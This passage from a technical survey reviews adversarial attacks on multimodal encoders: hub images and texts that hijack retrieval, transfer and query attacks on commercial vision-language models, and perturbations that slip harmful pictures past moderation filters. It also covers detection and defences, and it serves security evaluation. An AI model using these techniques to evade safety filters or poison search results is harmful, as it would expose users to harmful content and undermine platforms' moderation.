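These figures also fit the averaging argument. Two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219 on ImageBind, and the square root of that is 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. The same reasoning shows why 100 captions are enough. If the average similarity between captions is $s$, the average of $n$ random captions has an expected similarity to a new caption of about

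$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1-s)/n}}$$

For $s = 0.219$, this is 0.40 with 10 captions and 0.46 with 100, and it never exceeds 0.47. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using more than 100 captions barely improved the attack. When they replaced the average with the single most central caption, the hub's share of first places fell from 85% to 12%.

The attack worked on every encoder they tried, though not for every kind of search:

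| Encoder | Search | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | text to photo | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT | text to photo | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | text to photo | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| AudioCLIP | text to photo | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| ImageBind | text to sound | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| AudioCLIP | text to sound | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| ImageBind | photo to photo | 5.5% | 87.7% |
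| OpenCLIP, ViT | photo to photo | 4.1% | 90.7% |

The hub rarely came first when the queries were photos. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modality gap is responsible. On ImageBind, a random photo has an average similarity of only 0.014 to texts but 0.292 to other photos. When a photo query searches other photos, the competing results are therefore much closer to the query, and a hub needs a higher similarity to outrank them. The high top-ten figures are also less impressive than they look, because this index held only 200 bird photos, so a random photo would make the top ten 5% of the time.

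### Hubs for a single topic

An attacker who sells running shoes gains little from appearing in searches for wedding cakes, and a photo that appears everywhere is easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore also built hubs for particular topics by averaging only the captions about each topic. They defined a topic either by a keyword, such as every caption containing "cars", or by grouping the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters with similar embeddings.

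The cluster hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster, while the keyword hubs ranked first for only 28.6% of captions with the keyword. The averaging argument predicts a difference in this direction, because captions in a cluster resemble each other by construction, so their average lies closer to each of them than it would if the captions only shared a word.

The cluster hubs stand out more than the keyword hubs because they also ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions. Zhang and colleagues call this a modest trade-off, but out of nearly 25,000 captions it is more than 2,000, about 20 times the count for the strongest natural hub. A keyword hub ranked first for 0.2% of unrelated captions, or about 50, fewer than the strongest natural hub.

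### Corrections that stop some hubs

A search engine can correct for hubs by lowering the scores of items that are close to everything. The simplest method subtracts each item's average similarity to a bank of typical queries. With the ImageBind averages, this lowers the universal hub's score from 0.392 to about 0 and the correct photo's from 0.311 to about 0.30, so the correct photo ranks above the hub. Lin and colleagues use a similar subtraction while training an encoder. Cross-domain similarity local scaling, which *MINER* (2026) describes, instead subtracts both the query's average similarity to its nearest items and the item's average similarity to its nearest queries.

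Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation, which divides an item's exponentiated score by a sum of exponentiated similarities to the bank queries closest to it. They built their hubs without accounting for this correction. With the correction, the universal hub never ranked first, and its top-ten appearances fell from 99% to 12%. Correct photos ranked first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than in the clean index without the correction, probably because normalisation also demoted natural hubs.

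It did little against hubs for a single topic. Cluster hubs still ranked first for 95.3% of their captions, and keyword hubs for 22.9%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the bank contains typical queries, which differ from the narrow set that the hub targets. Being close to 25 captions in 25,000 hardly raises a hub's average similarity to the bank. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that corrections for natural hubs worked less well when the query bank differed greatly from the items in the index.

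The computation needed for the correction creates a further gap. The search engine has to recalculate the correction whenever someone adds an item, and a new hub is not penalized until it does. With a variant that reduces computation by using only part of the bank, the universal hub still ranked first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%.

Changing images before embedding them is a poor defence against hubs. Compression, blurring and similar steps lowered ordinary search accuracy by an average of 14.1%. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for those steps when optimising the hub, it still came first for 24.6% of captions.

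### Hubs built without the target's weights

The results so far assume white-box access. For a black-box test, Zhang and colleagues built each hub using three of their four encoders and tried it on the fourth. The hub ranked first for 76.9% of captions on ImageBind and 76.2% on OpenCLIP's ViT model, but for 0.2% or less on AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP's ResNet-50.

The two successes are weak evidence of transfer. ImageBind reuses OpenCLIP's encoders, and the two models have almost identical accuracy on the clean index (48.4% and 48.5%), so an attacker with one of them practically has the other. The test does show that hiding a model's weights gives little protection if the model reuses a public encoder.

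A second method works without a similar encoder. It changes the photo at random, queries the target model for the new embedding, and keeps changes that bring the embedding closer to the average caption embedding. After 100,000 queries, the hubs ranked first for 0.7% to 5% of captions and in the top ten for 15% to 23%.

The researchers also used hubs built with OpenCLIP to attack an image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application uses its own variant of CLIP. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of photo queries and in the top five for 31.7%, while the share of queries for which the correct bird ranked first fell only from 25.4% to 24.5%. The test used photo-to-photo search, where white-box attacks had been least effective, so it provides little evidence of how a commercial text-to-photo search would fare.

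An attacker may also have to guess what users search for. Universal hubs built from captions of video clips ranked first for 35.8% of MS-COCO captions. The figure was 10.6% for hubs built from descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for hubs built from a bird dataset. Cluster hubs ranked first for 72% to 97% of the captions in their cluster, but the researchers formed those clusters from the attacker's captions and the target captions together, which a real attacker could not do without seeing users' queries.

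### A meaningless text that matches many photos

A text is harder to steer than a photo, but Deguchi and colleagues found hub texts by a search in three stages:

1. **Average.** They normalised and averaged the image embeddings of 5,000 MS-COCO photos.
2. **Decode.** They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their embeddings, then gave it the average image embedding. It produced 4,096 candidate texts, and they kept the one with the highest average similarity to the photos.
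3. **Refine.** They picked a position in the text at random, tried every token in the vocabulary there, and kept the 5 to 20 best versions. They repeated this until no replacement raised the average similarity.

The last stage is necessary because the average of many image embeddings lies in the image cluster, and the embeddings of ordinary sentences fall outside it. In Deguchi and colleagues' plot of the search, the text's embedding moves out of the text cluster and towards the centre of the images. The resulting text for the CLIP model ViT-B/32 starts with "today color photo" and continues with about 20 unrelated fragments. The refinement took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors. It uses embeddings but not gradients, so an attacker could run it against any service that returns embeddings and allows enough requests.

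The researchers compared the hub text with captions that people had written for each photo. They scored both with CLIPScore, which developers use to grade automatic captions. It equals 2.5 times the cosine similarity, with negative values set to 0. On ViT-B/32, the hub text averaged 0.842 and the human captions 0.759, or 0.34 and 0.30 as cosine similarities. The same meaningless text scored higher than the human caption on 78.6% of the photos.

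They ran a separate search for each of ten models and tested the results on MS-COCO and on nocaps, a collection with a wider range of objects that played no part in the search:

| Model | Human, MS-COCO | Hub text, MS-COCO | Human, nocaps | Hub text, nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.623 | 0.622 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 | 0.654 | 0.701 | 0.631 | 0.663 |
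| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.729 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 0.714 | 0.680 |
| Apple DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.737 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 0.837 | 0.841 |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 0.841 | 0.814 |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.628 |

The hub text beat the human captions for all ten models on MS-COCO but for only five on nocaps. It fell short on the three LAION models, Apple's ViT-H/14-378 and, narrowly, CLIP ViT-L/14. The Apple model's hub text fell short despite having the largest lead of all on MS-COCO. A hub text is partly fitted to the photos used in the search, so a test on one collection can overstate how well it works on others. It can still do harm when its average falls short. On LAION's ViT-H/14, it beat the human caption for 35% of the nocaps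 photos.

Deguchi and colleagues also added the hub text to an index of captions and used the MS-COCO photos as queries. On Apple's ViT-H/14-378, adding this one text cut the share of photos with a correct caption ranked first from 70.4% to 41.1%. The drop on CLIP ViT-B/32 was smaller, from 50.5% to 44.2%, although the hub text beat most human captions there. In a search, it has to beat the best caption in the index, not just a single caption. SigLIP2, a newer encoder with a different training objective, fell from 69.4% to 54.2%. As a control, they added a randomly chosen caption to the ViT-B/32 index, and it had no effect.

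Inserting 1,000 copies did not make the top result any worse, but it pushed correct captions far down the list. On the Apple model, the share of correct captions in the first 1,000 results fell from 99.7% to 24.2%. Removing duplicates would prevent this version of the attack. A language model could also flag the text as gibberish, but Deguchi and colleagues warn that such a filter might remove legitimate entries full of technical terms.

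### Testing an index for hubs

A tester can look for hubs by running many queries and counting how often each item appears among the top results. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this. With 10,000 queries, 20 results per query and 5,000 items, the average item appears 40 times.

The tool expresses each item's count $h_i$ as a distance from the median, in units of the typical deviation:

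$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \text{median}(h)}{\text{median}_j\,|h_j - \text{median}(h)|}$$

The mean and standard deviation would work badly here because a large hub inflates both. Suppose seven items have counts of 32, 36, 38, 40, 43, 45 and 4,000. The last one is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, but its $z$ is 990. The formula for $z$ fails when a large index gets too few queries. With 10,000 queries and a million items, at least 80% of the items never appear, so both medians are 0. The tester can then run more queries or rank the items by count.

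Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two indexes of about 5,000 images. Nine were among the ten highest-scoring items, and all ten were among the top 20. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers planted ideal embeddings directly, whereas an attacker has to alter a real photo, which moves its embedding only part of the way to the average. They also did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it.

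Detecting hubs that target a single topic requires a separate count for each topic. A topic with 25 captions in 25,000 contributes about ten queries to a random sample of 10,000. A hub that appears for all ten, and for nothing else, still has a lower count than the average item. When Habler and colleagues planted ten such hubs alongside 15 harmless items that appeared across topics, the harmless items had the ten highest scores. Restricting the queries to the hubs' topic revealed every planted hub.

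The test queries should also be the kind that users submit. Habler and colleagues' tool can use items from the index as queries, but a test with photos may miss a hub built for text queries, since hubs did poorly in photo-to-photo search.

To decide which counts are suspicious, the tester needs a clean index for comparison. Habler and colleagues ran their tool on a million web passages with no planted hubs. The tool combines the count with other signals into one score, which was below 5 for 99.9% of passages and below 10 for every passage they flagged. The planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating anything above 10. But those hubs came from the small test indexes, and the threshold may not suit another collection. A safer baseline is a snapshot of the tester's own index from before it accepted outside uploads, tested with the same queries and number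 of results.

A high count alone does not prove an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' bird index, some ordinary photos came first for up to 100 queries, and a natural hub was relevant to 28 queries on average. Someone therefore has to check how many of the queries that returned each of the highest-scoring items are answered by that item.

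## Testing models whose internals are hidden

Many commercial encoders and vision-language models are available only as online services, so an evaluator cannot use the white-box method of matching a photo to a chosen text on them. The evaluator can instead build collisions on open encoders and test whether they transfer to the closed model. The evaluator can also search for collisions by querying the closed model many times. A combined test starts with the transferred images and improves them with queries.

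Parts of a closed system may also be public. In *CoGA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a "gray-box" case, in which an attacker knows a system's encoders but not the parts that combine or interpret their embeddings. They consider this realistic because many developers build on public encoders but keep the full design secret. If the documentation names an encoder whose weights are public, a white-box test of that encoder is more informative than any black-box test.

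### Transfer from open encoders

An open encoder that stands in for the closed one is called a surrogate. With $K$ surrogates $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average of the white-box losses:

$$L_{\text{transfer}}(\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-\cos\left(\theta_i^{(\text{image})}(x+\delta),\, \theta_i^{(\text{text})}(y)\right)\right]$$

Each surrogate embeds both the altered photo $x+\delta$ and the target text $y$, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. A change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate lowers only that surrogate's term, so minimizing the sum favors changes that work on all of them. These changes are more likely to work on an encoder outside the set.

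The researchers ran this search for 300 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows how often each target encoder gave the altered photos the chosen label.

| Built on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP ViT | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
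| Both OpenCLIP models | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

ImageBind builds on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches. AudioCLIP builds on a version that uses ResNet-50, an older design that slides small filters across the picture. Collisions, much like hubs, transferred between models with the same design but almost never between models with different designs.

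The bottom row gives only limited evidence of transfer. The two OpenCLIP models in that row are the surrogates, so their scores do not measure transfer. ImageBind and AudioCLIP are each closely related to one of the surrogates, and that surrogate alone had already achieved 100% and 88%, respectively. The joint search shows that one photo can mislead both families at once, but the experiment included no unrelated encoder, so it did not test whether using two surrogates helps against one.

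Even a related model may differ too much for collisions to transfer. They did not transfer to the final version of AudioCLIP, so the table uses a partly trained version that is probably closer to the original CLIP.

### Queries alone and the combined method

If a service returns embeddings, an evaluator can use a random search like the one that built hubs through queries, keeping each change that improves a score. Zhang and colleagues describe an objective that draws the photo towards the target label and away from others, which corresponds to minimising

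$$L_{\text{query}} = -s(x+\delta,y) + \log \sum_{y' \in N} e^{s(x+\delta,\,y')}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $N$ is a set of other labels. (The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but that would reward closeness to the other labels.)

They tested this on black-box versions of two open encoders and on Amazon's Titan, again with a limit of 16/255. Each run stopped once the classifier gave the chosen label or after 100,000 queries.

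| Encoder | Average queries | Chosen label | Similarity to chosen label | Matched-pair similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 18,942 | 98% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| AudioCLIP | 4,112 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Titan | 20,919 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Titan, combined method | 18,019 | 42% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The combined method starts the search from photos that already match the target on the surrogates. Only 3% of those photos fooled Titan directly, so a transfer test alone would have made Titan look nearly immune. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either Titan derives partly from CLIP or the combined method also works on unrelated encoders, but the results do not show which.

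The Titan tests used only 50 photos. The 95% confidence intervals are about 19% to 44% for queries alone and 29% to 56% for the combined method. Both results show that Titan is vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that the combined method is better.

Zhang and colleagues cite a price of $0.00006 per query and estimate that 100 photos cost $126 with queries alone and $108 with the combined method. These estimates are probably too low. The reported average of 20,919 queries probably covers only successful runs, because the average would have been at least 70,000 if the 70% of runs that failed had each used the full 100,000. Counting failed runs at that limit, each successful collision costs about $15 with queries alone and $9 with the combined method, which is still cheap.

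Some services return only a label, which makes it harder to tell whether a small change has helped. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate models to guide the search. In a test against CLIP, adding more surrogates significantly improved the search, although they were image classifiers trained on ImageNet rather than on image-text pairs. Surrogates used together can therefore help even when their training differs greatly from the target's.

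### A wrong label needs little similarity

The query-built photos that fooled ImageBind were slightly less similar to the chosen label than matched pairs usually are. White-box search at the same perturbation limit produced photos much closer to their targets, with a similarity of 0.96, but its success rate was only two percentage points higher. The classifier picks the label most similar to the photo, so a photo can fool it without having features nearly identical to the target's.

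The image generator needed a higher similarity than zero-shot classification did, because it works from the embedding itself and has no list of labels to choose from. When the photos' average similarity was 0.26, the target was among the top five labels for only 3% of the generated pictures. Extending the search to 100,000 queries raised the average similarity to 0.37 and this share to 58%, while the success rate in zero-shot classification stayed at 98%.

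An evaluator cannot rule out misclassification by checking for unusually high similarities, because a similarity of 0.26 is ordinary for a photo and its correct label. A search that stops when the label changes may also underestimate the risk to a generator.

### Commercial vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models usually return text rather than embeddings. Researchers therefore alter a photo so that its embeddings in open encoders match those of a target, prompt the closed model to describe the photo, and judge whether the description fits the target. If it does, the collision affects the model's output, but the test does not show how close the photo's features are to the target's inside the closed model.

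The strongest methods use another photo as the target instead of a text. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that matching images to images transfers better than matching images to texts. But in the white-box tests on open encoders, aiming directly at the text worked better.

M-Attack takes a random crop of the altered photo at each step and matches it to the target photo on several CLIP encoders. A match that holds across different crops is less likely to depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Matching the whole photo without cropping gave the highest similarity on the open encoders but the lowest success on the closed models, because the match had overfitted the open encoders. High similarity on open encoders is therefore a poor predictor of success on closed models.

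The researchers had each closed model describe the altered photo and the target photo. A second language model scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score above 0.3 counted as success. As a separate check, people assigned each target photo keywords such as "kid, eating, cake", and the researchers counted how many appeared in the description.

With a limit of 16/255 and 100 pairs of photos, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pairs for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% for o1, 78% for Gemini 2.0, 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When success required matching every keyword, the rates fell to 13% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.0 and 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many successes therefore reproduced the target's general subject but not all its details.

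The same group's later work, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from successive crops were nearly unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer divides its input into a fixed grid, so a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Their new version averages the gradients of $K$ crops in each step. If each gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of their average is at most

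$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 times the original variance. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to one crop and keeps what they share. The new version also adds a few photos similar to the target, so that the search is directed toward the target's meaning rather than one exact embedding.

The table shows the success rates of the new version on models available in 2026. The keyword column uses the 100-pair test at 16/255.

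| Model | 16/255, 100 pairs | 16/255, 1,000 pairs | 8/255 | 4/255 | All keywords matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% | 44% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% | 51% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% | 49% | 19% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | not reported | not reported | not reported | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% | 98% | 57% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% | 69% | 20% | 35% |

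Adding two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the 100-pair rates to 73% for Astra, 75% for Sol and 83% for Luna. The lower rates for the GPT-6 models were therefore partly due to the choice of surrogates.

The figures are less precise than they look. In a separate comparison of perturbation limits, the same method at 16/255 scored 58% on Luna instead of 76%, and 68% on Astra instead of 60%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the descriptions from every model, including its own. Changes of 16/255 are sometimes visible. People told to look for altered photos identified 42% of them at this limit and 27% at 8/255.

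Later models were not consistently safer. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different models judged the older and newer results, so the sizes of these changes are approximate. Reasoning also gave little protection. The new version succeeded on 98% of pairs with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that can zoom in on parts of an image. The model sometimes detected something odd in the photo but still gave an answer close to the target.

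### Evidence that transfer is limited

Attacks that succeed on open models can fail on commercial ones. On three open models, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that 89% to 96% of altered images produced the chosen result. When Zhao and colleagues ran its code on the six commercial models above, the rates were 1% to 4%. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the method also relies on generated reference images that were not public, and Zhao and colleagues used the target image instead.

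An attack may also score highly on an open model only because that model shares an encoder with the surrogate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its surrogate, and two of its targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain the same encoder. The paper also tests models with different encoders, including InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, and those results are better evidence of transfer.

Models can also differ after the encoder. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, point out that a vision-language model passes the encoder's output through an adapter, which converts it into a form the language model can use. Adapters vary between models, so two systems can treat the same visual features differently. One weak black-box attack in the paper only changed a description from a bird eating an "apple" to a bird pecking at "food".

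Their own method does not require a chosen target. It pushes the photo away from its correct description and trains a substitute adapter to imitate the missing part of the closed system. On average, this lowered measures of caption quality by 58% and accuracy on questions about images by 32 percent or percentage points (the reported drop could mean either). Breaking a correct description is easier than imposing a particular false one, so these results do not show that an attacker could choose what the model reports.

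The evidence for audio is similar. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) altered only the sound in inputs to four models that combine audio, video and text. Their attacks, which also had no chosen target, succeeded up to 96% of the time, but transfer between models and encoders was limited, so the rates for photos should not be assumed to apply to audio. Better methods may still improve transfer for audio, as matching across many surrogates and random crops greatly improved it for images.

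Attack success rates can depend heavily on how success is defined. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports rates of about 67% on both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, although M-Attack's rates on the two models had differed widely. The 2026 paper counts an attack as successful when CLIP's similarity score for the image and its caption falls below a reference value, whatever the caption says. If the reference were the original caption's score, ordinary variation in wording could produce a rate near 50%.

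### Why a failed transfer test is weak evidence of safety

A successful test proves that at least one collision exists, but a failed test shows only that one method, with one set of surrogates and one perturbation limit, did not find any. In tests on AudioCLIP, collisions succeeded 1% of the time when the surrogate was OpenCLIP's ViT model and 88% of the time when it was the ResNet-50 model.

Better methods can also overturn a reassuring result. AttackVLM, an early transfer method, scored 2% on GPT-4o in the test where M-Attack scored 95%. On GPT-6.1 Sol, AttackVLM scored 1% to 3% and the newest version of M-Attack scored 61%. An evaluator who had used only AttackVLM would have concluded that both models were almost immune. A larger sample would not have corrected this, because zero successes in 100 trials would put the true success rate below about 4% with 95% confidence only for the method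 tested.

An attack that fails to produce the chosen description may still prevent a model from describing the photo properly. Li, Zhao and colleagues examined failed attacks by one earlier method and found that 21% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 75% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", even though the photos did not collide with their targets.

To help interpret a failed test, the evaluator can first run the altered photos on an open model that is known to be vulnerable and was not among the surrogates. If the photos fail there too, the attack itself may be at fault. The evaluator should also judge unaltered photos in the same way, because some will match the target by chance. In tests of AttackVLM on Astra and Sol, 12% to 15% of descriptions contained at least one target keyword. That rate hardly changed between limits on alterations of 4/255 and 16/255,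 so most of those matches were probably coincidences.

If a transfer test fails and the closed service returns embeddings or scores, the evaluator should try a query-based test that starts from the same photos, as with Titan. Whatever the result, the evaluator should record the model version and date, the surrogates, the perturbation limit, the number of queries and the exact success criterion. Providers update their models, so the evaluator also needs to keep the altered photos and test them again after each update.

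## What collisions do to classifiers and moderation

A moderation classifier decides whether content breaks a policy. Collisions can make it miss content that does or flag content that doesn't. Some classifiers compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases from the policy, some pass the image's embedding to a small trained classifier, and others give the image and the policy to a vision-language model. The design affects how close an altered image has to get to its target before the verdict changes.

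### Comparing an image with policy phrases

The simplest design is zero-shot classification with policy phrases as labels. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight image filters, including Q16, which researchers often use to find "morally negative" pictures. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two stored text embeddings, one for each verdict. Its developers adjusted these embeddings on labelled pictures instead of writing the phrases by hand.

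If the picture's embedding is $e$, the harmful phrase's is $t_h$ and the harmless phrase's is $t_s$, all of length 1, the filter flags the picture when

$$e \cdot t_h > e \cdot t_s, \quad\text{or}\quad e \cdot (t_h - t_s) > 0$$

As with any zero-shot classifier, the attacker only has to overcome the decision margin. If a violent photo has a similarity of 0.27 to the harmful phrase and 0.22 to the harmless one, the attacker needs a shift of a little over 0.05. This is about a tenth of the average gain that changes of 1/255 produced on ImageBind.

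Other filters use a list of forbidden phrases and flag any picture that comes too close to one of them. A longer list makes a harmful picture harder to hide, because it has to stay below the threshold for every phrase. It also makes it easier to get a harmless picture flagged, because the picture has to pass the threshold for only one phrase. Salman and colleagues matched ordinary photos to 992 toxic phrases on ImageBind, and a filter with those phrases on its list would probably flag most of the photos.

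### Training a small classifier on the embedding

A developer can also label a few thousand pictures and train a classifier on their embeddings. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which computes $w \cdot e + b$ and flags the picture if the result is positive. Two of the filters in UnsafeBench, MultiHeaded and NSFW Detector, do this with CLIP embeddings. Q16's rule is the same formula with $w = t_h - t_s$ and $b = 0$, so the two designs have the same weakness.

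Keeping $w$ secret gives limited protection if the encoder is public. Let $e$ be the embedding of an altered harmful picture and $e'$ that of a harmless input, both of length 1. Their scores differ by

$$|w \cdot (e - e')| \le \|w\|\,\|e - e'\| = \|w\|\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(e, e')}$$

At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the square root is about 0.28. If the harmless input scores more than $0.28\,\|w\|$ below the flagging threshold, the altered picture also passes, whatever $w$ is. At a similarity of 0.57, the square root is about 0.93, so the guarantee is nearly useless.

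Because of the modality gap, a probe trained on pictures has few training examples near the text cluster, so its score for a text embedding may be arbitrary. A tester should therefore use both harmless photos and harmless texts as targets.

### Giving a model the image and the policy

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a moderation model with 3 billion parameters that answers yes-or-no questions. Its input has an instruction that sets the strictness, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content itself, which can be text, an image or both. The model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and the safety score is

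$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict depends only on whether $z_{\text{yes}}$ is larger than $z_{\text{no}}$. An operator changes the policy by rewriting the question.

The image still passes through an encoder, so a collision there can change the answer. But, as with LLaVA, an attacker usually has to control the vectors for many patches, not just one embedding.

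The wording of the policy also matters. Qu and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall $R$ (the share of violating items that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-4V scored 0.61 when prompted only for a verdict and 0.71 when the prompt included a definition of unsafe content and an instruction to ignore the model's own definition.

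A model that accepts images and text together can also miss harm that arises only from their combination. In Shieldstral's training data, a combined item counts as unsafe if either its image or its text is unsafe alone. This rule produces no examples of a photo and a question that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

### Moderating several modalities from internal features

A separate moderation model adds delay. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoid most of it by reusing vectors that a model computes anyway while it processes a user's prompt. Their method has three steps:

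1. For each layer of the model, calculate the average similarity of matched pairs, such as images and their captions, minus that of mismatched pairs.
2. Choose the layer with the largest difference. For images in Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, this was layer 22 of 28.
3. Average that layer's vectors over the whole prompt and train a small network on the result to detect harmful prompts.

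The researchers built detectors for text, images and audio, each on a different host model. They showed that one method works for all three modalities, but did not test a single detector on all three. The image detector caught 95% of harmful image-and-question pairs on average and 80% of disguised harmful requests written inside pictures. The audio detector averaged 93%.

The image results are less impressive than they look. These benchmarks count how many harmful prompts the detector catches, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. All 517 harmless training pairs came from one dataset, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that dataset's style. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary images or a test with small pixel changes.

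Choosing the layer where images and texts are most alike may also make cross-modal collisions easier to build, though Verma and colleagues did not test this. However, if an altered picture has the internal features of a harmless request, the host model may treat it as harmless too and give a harmless answer. This protection is only partial, because the detector uses an average from one layer while the host model uses every vector in every layer. It does not help with pictures posted for people to look at, since viewers see the picture and not its features.

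A different system with nearly the same name, *OmniGuard* (2025), uses models that reason about text, images, video and audio before classifying them.

### Harmful content read as harmless

UnsafeBench is unusual in reporting the same filters' accuracy on both unaltered and perturbed pictures. It contains about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories. For each open filter, Qu and colleagues drew three samples of 500 pictures that the filter had classified correctly, and altered each picture by at most 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.5/255. They tried random noise and several gradient methods, including projected gradient descent and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the filter's classification.

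The table gives results for real pictures. The last three columns show the share that the filter still classified correctly.

| Filter | Clean F1, sexual content | Random noise | Projected gradient descent | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | not covered | 100% | 0.2% | 17% |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 100% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.83 | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| NSFW Detector | 0.78 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 42% |
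| NudeNet | 0.65 | 100% | 0% | 9% |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 95% | 71% | 46% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 99.5% | 47% | 16% |

The first four filters use CLIP embeddings, and NudeNet is a smaller network trained from scratch. Projected gradient descent reversed at least 99.8% of their correct classifications, while random noise of the same size changed almost none. The filter that scored best on unaltered images did no better under attack than the others.

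These attacks targeted each filter's final decision, not a chosen embedding. The altered pictures are collisions that affect that decision, but the experiment doesn't show how close their embeddings came. The percentages also combine false positives and false negatives, so they don't measure recall under attack.

LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the two vision-language models, did clearly better, but the 71% and 47% overstate their robustness. DeepFool lowered the figures to 46% and 16%, and an attacker can pick whichever method works. Trying both on each picture could lower them further, because some pictures that withstood one method may have failed under the other. Qu and colleagues' headline averages are higher than 71% and 47%, partly because they include random noise. Their attacks also used gradients through the whole model to push it towards a target sentence, and attacking only the image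 encoder might have worked better.

All these percentages exclude pictures that the filter misclassified before the attack. If a filter classifies 80% of clean pictures correctly, and still classifies 46% of those correctly after an attacker alters them, it is right on only about 37% of all pictures.

Six of the seven filters were easier to fool with AI-generated pictures. The conventional filters tended to be less confident about these pictures, so a smaller change was enough to reverse the classification. GPT-4V had the best overall score on unaltered images, but Qu and colleagues couldn't attack it this way because its gradients are not public, so the benchmark has no robustness figure for it.

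A version of LLaVA trained on the same labelled pictures reached an F1 of 0.84 on held-out pictures and kept 93% of its correct verdicts under a projected gradient descent attack. The training included no perturbed pictures, so it is unclear why robustness rose so much. A stronger attack might give a lower percentage.

### Harmless content read as harmful

Zhang and colleagues altered thermal images of street scenes to match the text "A criminal with a gun". The share of automatic descriptions that GPT-4o judged unsafe rose from 0% to 68%, according to a table in the paper (the main text gives 64%). If this test used 100 images, like most of the others in the paper, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 76%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. A system that moderated images through automatic descriptions could flag empty streets as unsafe.

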